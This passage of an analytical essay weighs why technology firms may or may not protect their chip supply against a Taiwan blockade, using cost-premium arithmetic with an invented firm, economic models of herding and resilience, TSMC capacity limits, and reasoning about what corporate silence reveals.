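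SpaceX's orbital data centres could make it even more vulnerable. The company plans to start launching AI satellites with Nvidia hardware in 2027, and it warns investors that the satellites will be hard to repair or upgrade in orbit. In a chip shortage, engineers on the ground could take working chips from one broken machine to repair another, but they couldn't do that with a satellite.

SpaceX has one useful reserve in the computing capacity it rents to others. In August it announced a further $6.7 billion of rental contracts, covering only six months from October 2026. If a blockade began during those contracts, SpaceX could decline to renew them and use the machines for xAI's models within months.

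## Why firms may not prepare, or may prepare in silence

Tesla ordered chips from Texas at least partly because Elon Musk feared an attack on Taiwan. Hardly any other technology firm is publicly known to have spent money for that reason. The others may have decided that protection costs more than it is worth, or they may have prepared without telling anyone. Some of their possible reasons for doing nothing are stronger than others, and some look weaker after simple arithmetic.

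### What American chips cost

Industry executives told Mickle that chips made in the United States cost over 25% more because materials, labour and permits are more expensive there. Lisa Su gave a lower figure in July 2025, when AMD was still waiting for its first chips from Arizona. She expected them to cost "more than 5% but less than 20%" more than similar parts from Taiwan and thought they were worth the extra cost, according to Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Says Chips From TSMC’s US Plant Cost 5% to 20%* (2025). Su was speaking in Washington, where a low figure would be welcome, while executives who had declined to buy American chips had reason to quote a high one.

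TSMC's extra costs in the United States may be smaller than the premium it charges there. López's *The U.S. Wins* puts the added cost of making a wafer in Arizona at under 10%, and relays a rumour that TSMC would raise its American prices by 30%. 3DTested's *TSMC's Arizona Fab 21 mass produces 4nm chips at a higher price* quotes C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, as saying that the company charges a little more in the United States partly for "geographic flexibility". Customers are therefore paying partly for safety, and TSMC collects that money whether or not a crisis comes.

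Chips made in America are also less advanced than Taiwan's. Mickle reports that an unofficial government rule requires TSMC to introduce its best technology in Taiwan first. TSMC's first Arizona plant makes 4-nanometre chips, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). Wei said on an October 2026 call, transcribed by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, that the second plant should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027. By then TSMC's Taiwanese plants will have been making 2-nanometre chips in volume for nearly two years.

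The lag is a serious drawback for a phone maker whose rivals all use the newest process, but it matters less for many other products. In the third quarter of 2026, 2-nanometre chips brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, while the 5-nanometre family, which includes 4-nanometre chips, brought in 28%. The lag is a good reason to keep a flagship product in Taiwan, but a firm could still move an older one.

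### When a more expensive chip is worth buying

Economists often assume that a firm will spend on resilience until another dollar saves less than a dollar of expected losses. *Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025) applies a version of this rule to firms that can pay to make disruptions less likely. The example of Alder Devices, an invented chip buyer, illustrates how the rule might work, using only assumed inputs.

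Alder spends $10 billion a year on chips from Taiwan. It moves 20% of its orders, worth $2 billion, to an American plant that charges 25% more, so it pays an extra $500 million a year. Each dollar of chips (at the Taiwanese price) supports $3 of gross profit. If Taiwan's supply stops for a year, the American chips save Alder $6 billion of that profit.

The $0.5 billion yearly premium pays for itself if the expected savings from the American chips are larger. The chips would save $6 billion in a one-year cutoff, so the break-even chance of a cutoff is 0.5 ÷ 6, or 8.3% a year. If a cutoff would last two years, they would save $12 billion and the break-even chance would fall to 4.2%.

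| Assumption | Break-even chance of a cutoff, per year |
|---|---|
| 25% premium, one-year cutoff | 8.3% |
| 25% premium, two-year cutoff | 4.2% |
| 25% premium, three-month cutoff | 33% |
| 20% premium, one-year cutoff | 6.7% |
| 5% premium, one-year cutoff | 1.7% |
| 25% premium, one-year cutoff, government replaces half the lost profit | 16.7% |
| Chips must return to Taiwan for packaging | None; the premium buys no protection |

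If Alder's managers put the chance of a year-long cutoff at 2% a year, they would refuse to pay a 25% premium but agree to pay 5%. An executive could therefore believe the CIA's entire briefing and still turn down American chips, if the premium was as high as the industry says. The refusal would be harder to defend at Su's lower figure.

The share of orders Alder moves does not affect the break-even chance, because the cost and the protection grow in proportion. A firm that cannot move most of its orders could still find it worthwhile to move a tenth of them.

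A year without chips might also bankrupt Alder, and a firm facing ruin should be willing to pay more than its average loss to avoid it, as homeowners do when they insure against fire. But the managers have to report the $0.5 billion every year, and if the annual chance of a cutoff is 2%, a chief executive who stays for five years has about a 90% chance of leaving before one begins. This fits Mickle's finding that American businesses cared more about quarterly profits than about geopolitical threats.

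The 100% tariff that the Trump administration threatened would raise the cost of Alder's Taiwanese chips from $2 billion to $4 billion a year. The American chips would still cost $2.5 billion, so moving the orders would save $1.5 billion a year.

### If everyone is hit at once

Bill Wiseman, who co-leads McKinsey's semiconductor practice, gave Mickle another explanation. He said executives do nothing because they think that "if we're screwed, everyone else is screwed". He was describing other people's thinking, and no executive in the article admits to it, but economists have found reasons why managers might behave this way.

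Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers can have good reason to copy one another's investments and ignore what they privately know, because this protects their reputations even though it is wasteful for society. If Alder's chief executive buys American chips alone and no blockade comes, shareholders will ask why Alder's costs are higher than its competitors'. A chief executive who does what everyone else does will share the blame with the whole industry if a blockade comes.

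Shared blame may protect executives less than they hope. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009 and found that boards were more likely to dismiss their chief executive when the whole industry was doing badly. A fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the chance of a forced departure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Luck and CEO Turnover* presents evidence against this and concludes that boards do not widely punish chief executives for bad luck. Neither finding establishes how a board would react to the loss of Taiwan, which would be far worse than an ordinary industry slump. Directors might also question whether the loss was bad luck after so many warnings.

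Wiseman's version has a clear weakness as a business argument, because a firm that still has chips when its competitors have none can take their customers. *Supply Chain Resilience* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2023) models firms that choose a cheap foreign supplier, a safer domestic one, or both. A single supplier can fail, or a shock can cut off every supplier in one country at once. The firms ignore some of the benefit that customers get from being able to buy their products, which pushes them to prepare less than would be best for society. They also count sales taken from disrupted rivals as a gain, although society gains less from these sales than they do, which pushes them to prepare too much.

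Which effect is larger depends on how customers respond to prices. Under one standard assumption about demand, the government should subsidise second suppliers. If customers become more sensitive to price as it rises, firms may already be spending more on resilience than is best for society. The model therefore does not prove in general that firms neglect shared disasters, but it shows that firms can have a reason to prepare for a disaster because it would also hit all their rivals.

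Alder would still need customers, and two estimates suggest that most of them would remain. McKinsey expected US output to fall by 11% without Taiwan's chips, and in an economic conflict simulated at MIT, US output was 4% below its expected level after three years. Buyers would probably bid against each other for whatever Alder could make. The government might stop Alder from profiting by capping prices or deciding who got the chips. Without such controls, Wiseman's executives would be giving up a great deal of money to any competitor that had prepared.

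Experience with ordinary disruptions may make firms overconfident about a Taiwan crisis. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) models firms that buy each part from several suppliers and invest in strengthening those relationships. Production continues when single relationships fail, but under some conditions a very small shock to the whole system can make output collapse. A chip buyer that got through a fire at one supplier and a strike at another may have good reason to trust its purchasing staff, but neither event tested whether it could manage without Taiwan.

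Firms also diversify less when their suppliers' risks are correlated, which leaves supply networks inefficiently fragile, according to the model in *Risk Propagation in Endogenous Supply Chains* (2024). Companies further down the chain would be willing to pay their suppliers to diversify, but the suppliers don't take this into account. An AI lab, for example, would benefit if Nvidia bought more chips from outside Taiwan, but Nvidia would pay the extra cost. The lab could offer to cover part of that cost in return for a first claim on those chips.

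### Counting on a rescue

A firm might also expect the government to rescue it. No executive appears to have said so publicly, so this is a guess, but a reasonable one, because Washington has already spent billions on chipmakers and taken a 10 percent stake in Intel, and the industry players in RAND's exercise wanted officials to take over chip distribution once Taiwan's plants had stopped.

Even a partial rescue would weaken the case for preparing. If Alder expected the government to replace half its lost profit, its American chips would save it only $3 billion, and the break-even annual chance of a cutoff would double to 16.7%. If it instead expected the US Navy to break a blockade within three months, the chips would save $1.5 billion, and the break-even chance would be 33.3%.

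The government can replace a firm's money much more easily than its processors, and it may not be ready to replace either. *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China* (Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a June 2023 MIT simulation in which economists, former policymakers and business leaders played through three years of economic conflict over Taiwan. China caught the US team off guard by cutting off chemicals and basic industrial materials. Gilboy and Heginbotham concluded that American planning for economic conflict had fallen behind military planning.

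Officials may have improved their plans since 2023, but a national reserve of leading-edge processors is still unrealistic, and hospitals and the armed forces would probably be supplied before a phone maker or an AI lab. CSIS found that firms and officials have tended to guess at each other's intentions, so a company counting on help should at least ask whether anyone plans to provide it.

### Nowhere else to buy

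The strongest reason for inaction is that firms have few alternatives to TSMC. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that demand far exceeded supply and that packaging was so tight it limited customers' growth. He expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030. He added that a customer changing foundry has to learn the new process, make test chips, prepare capacity with the foundry and increase production, which takes about five years in all.

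Wei has an obvious interest in making it sound hard to leave TSMC. But even by his estimate, a company that began after the White House briefing in autumn 2021 would be finishing about now, and one that began after the CIA briefing in July 2023 would finish in 2028. The lack of capacity is a much better excuse for being unprotected this year than for having waited five years. Buyers' earlier decisions also caused some of the shortage, since TSMC once planned three more Arizona plants than it had orders for.

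Building up stock is difficult too. Wei told analysts that TSMC checks the buildings, locations and server racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips do not end up in inventory. TSMC doesn't want to build plants for customers who are ordering more than they need, but a firm that wanted six months of AI processors in case of a blockade would look much like a hoarder. Chip designers hold some stock, as Nvidia's accounts show, though a large reserve would be awkward to request while other customers were waiting.

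TSMC is now expanding in the United States on a much larger scale. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company raised its planned investment there to $265 billion, for 12 chipmaking and packaging facilities. Wei gave no firm schedule. TSMC plans 13 new plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, according to the October call. A buyer that takes a share of TSMC's growth will therefore still get much of that added supply from Taiwan.

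### Reasons to keep quiet

Some firms may have prepared more than outsiders can see, and their sales in China are one reason to hide it. *In a Taiwan conflict, tough choices could come for Big Tech* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2024) states that Apple produced 95% of its hardware in China and that Tesla reportedly built over half its electric vehicles there. Each earned about 20% of its revenue in the country, while Microsoft, Apple and Google had earned only about 1% of theirs in Russia. Bresnick and Probasco were asking whether such companies would help Taiwan in a war, but the same dependence gives the companies a reason not to publish plans for one. Musk may have had this in mind when he warned analysts about "geopolitical risks" without naming Taiwan.

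Firms also have to stay on good terms with TSMC. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply chain sources who said that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more and more openly. Because TSMC decides how to divide scarce wafers, a customer may prefer not to announce that it is testing a rival's process. There is no public evidence that TSMC has punished anyone for doing so, and Nvidia bought its stake in Intel openly. This reason for silence would apply much more to plans to use a second foundry than to evacuation plans.

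Lawyers might also advise silence. If a firm had predicted a six-month shortage in writing and then done nothing, shareholders or customers could use the document against it in court. Firms may also worry about staff morale, since engineers in Taipei might look for other jobs if they read that head office had decided whom to fly home first. Both motives are plausible, but they are inferred, not taken from company statements.

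All four motives explain why firms keep exercises and written plans secret better than they explain secrecy about large orders, which foundries and often governments also know about. By July 2026, an analyst could ask Wei on a public call about American customers that were talking to Samsung and Intel.

### How much silence proves

The more often Taiwan exercises become public, the stronger a firm's silence is as evidence that it has not held one. The figures here are again assumptions. If 100 of 200 firms have held an exercise and 20% of exercises become public, outsiders hear about 20 firms. The other 180 are silent, and 80 of those have held an exercise. Hearing nothing about a firm therefore lowers the chance that it held one from 50% to 44% (80 ÷ 180).

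Suppose that 90% of costly measures become public. Outsiders then hear about 90 of the 100 firms that took one. Of the 110 firms they hear nothing about, only 10 took a costly measure, so hearing nothing about a firm lowers the chance that it took one from 50% to 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%.

| Assumed chance of becoming public | Before hearing nothing | After hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise, 20% | 50% | 44% |
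| Costly measure, 90% | 50% | 9% |

On these assumptions, about four in ten silent firms have held an exercise. No chip designer, cloud provider or AI lab has been publicly named as holding one, but given that share, this is weak evidence that none has.

The assumption of even starting odds is the easiest to dispute. Large companies employ people to rehearse crises, so someone might reasonably start at 80% for exercises, and silence would lower that only to 76%. Someone who thinks few firms would pay the premium for costly measures might start at 20% for those, and silence would lower that to about 2%.

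The 90% figure is also too high for some costly measures. It is reasonable for a multibillion-dollar foundry order, but a firm could rent a warehouse in Singapore or pay a packaging company to test one design without anyone noticing. If only half of such steps become public, an observer who starts at 50% and hears nothing should lower the estimate to 33%. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that a silent firm has no large order from a foundry outside Taiwan, but much less confident that it has no spare chips in a warehouse.
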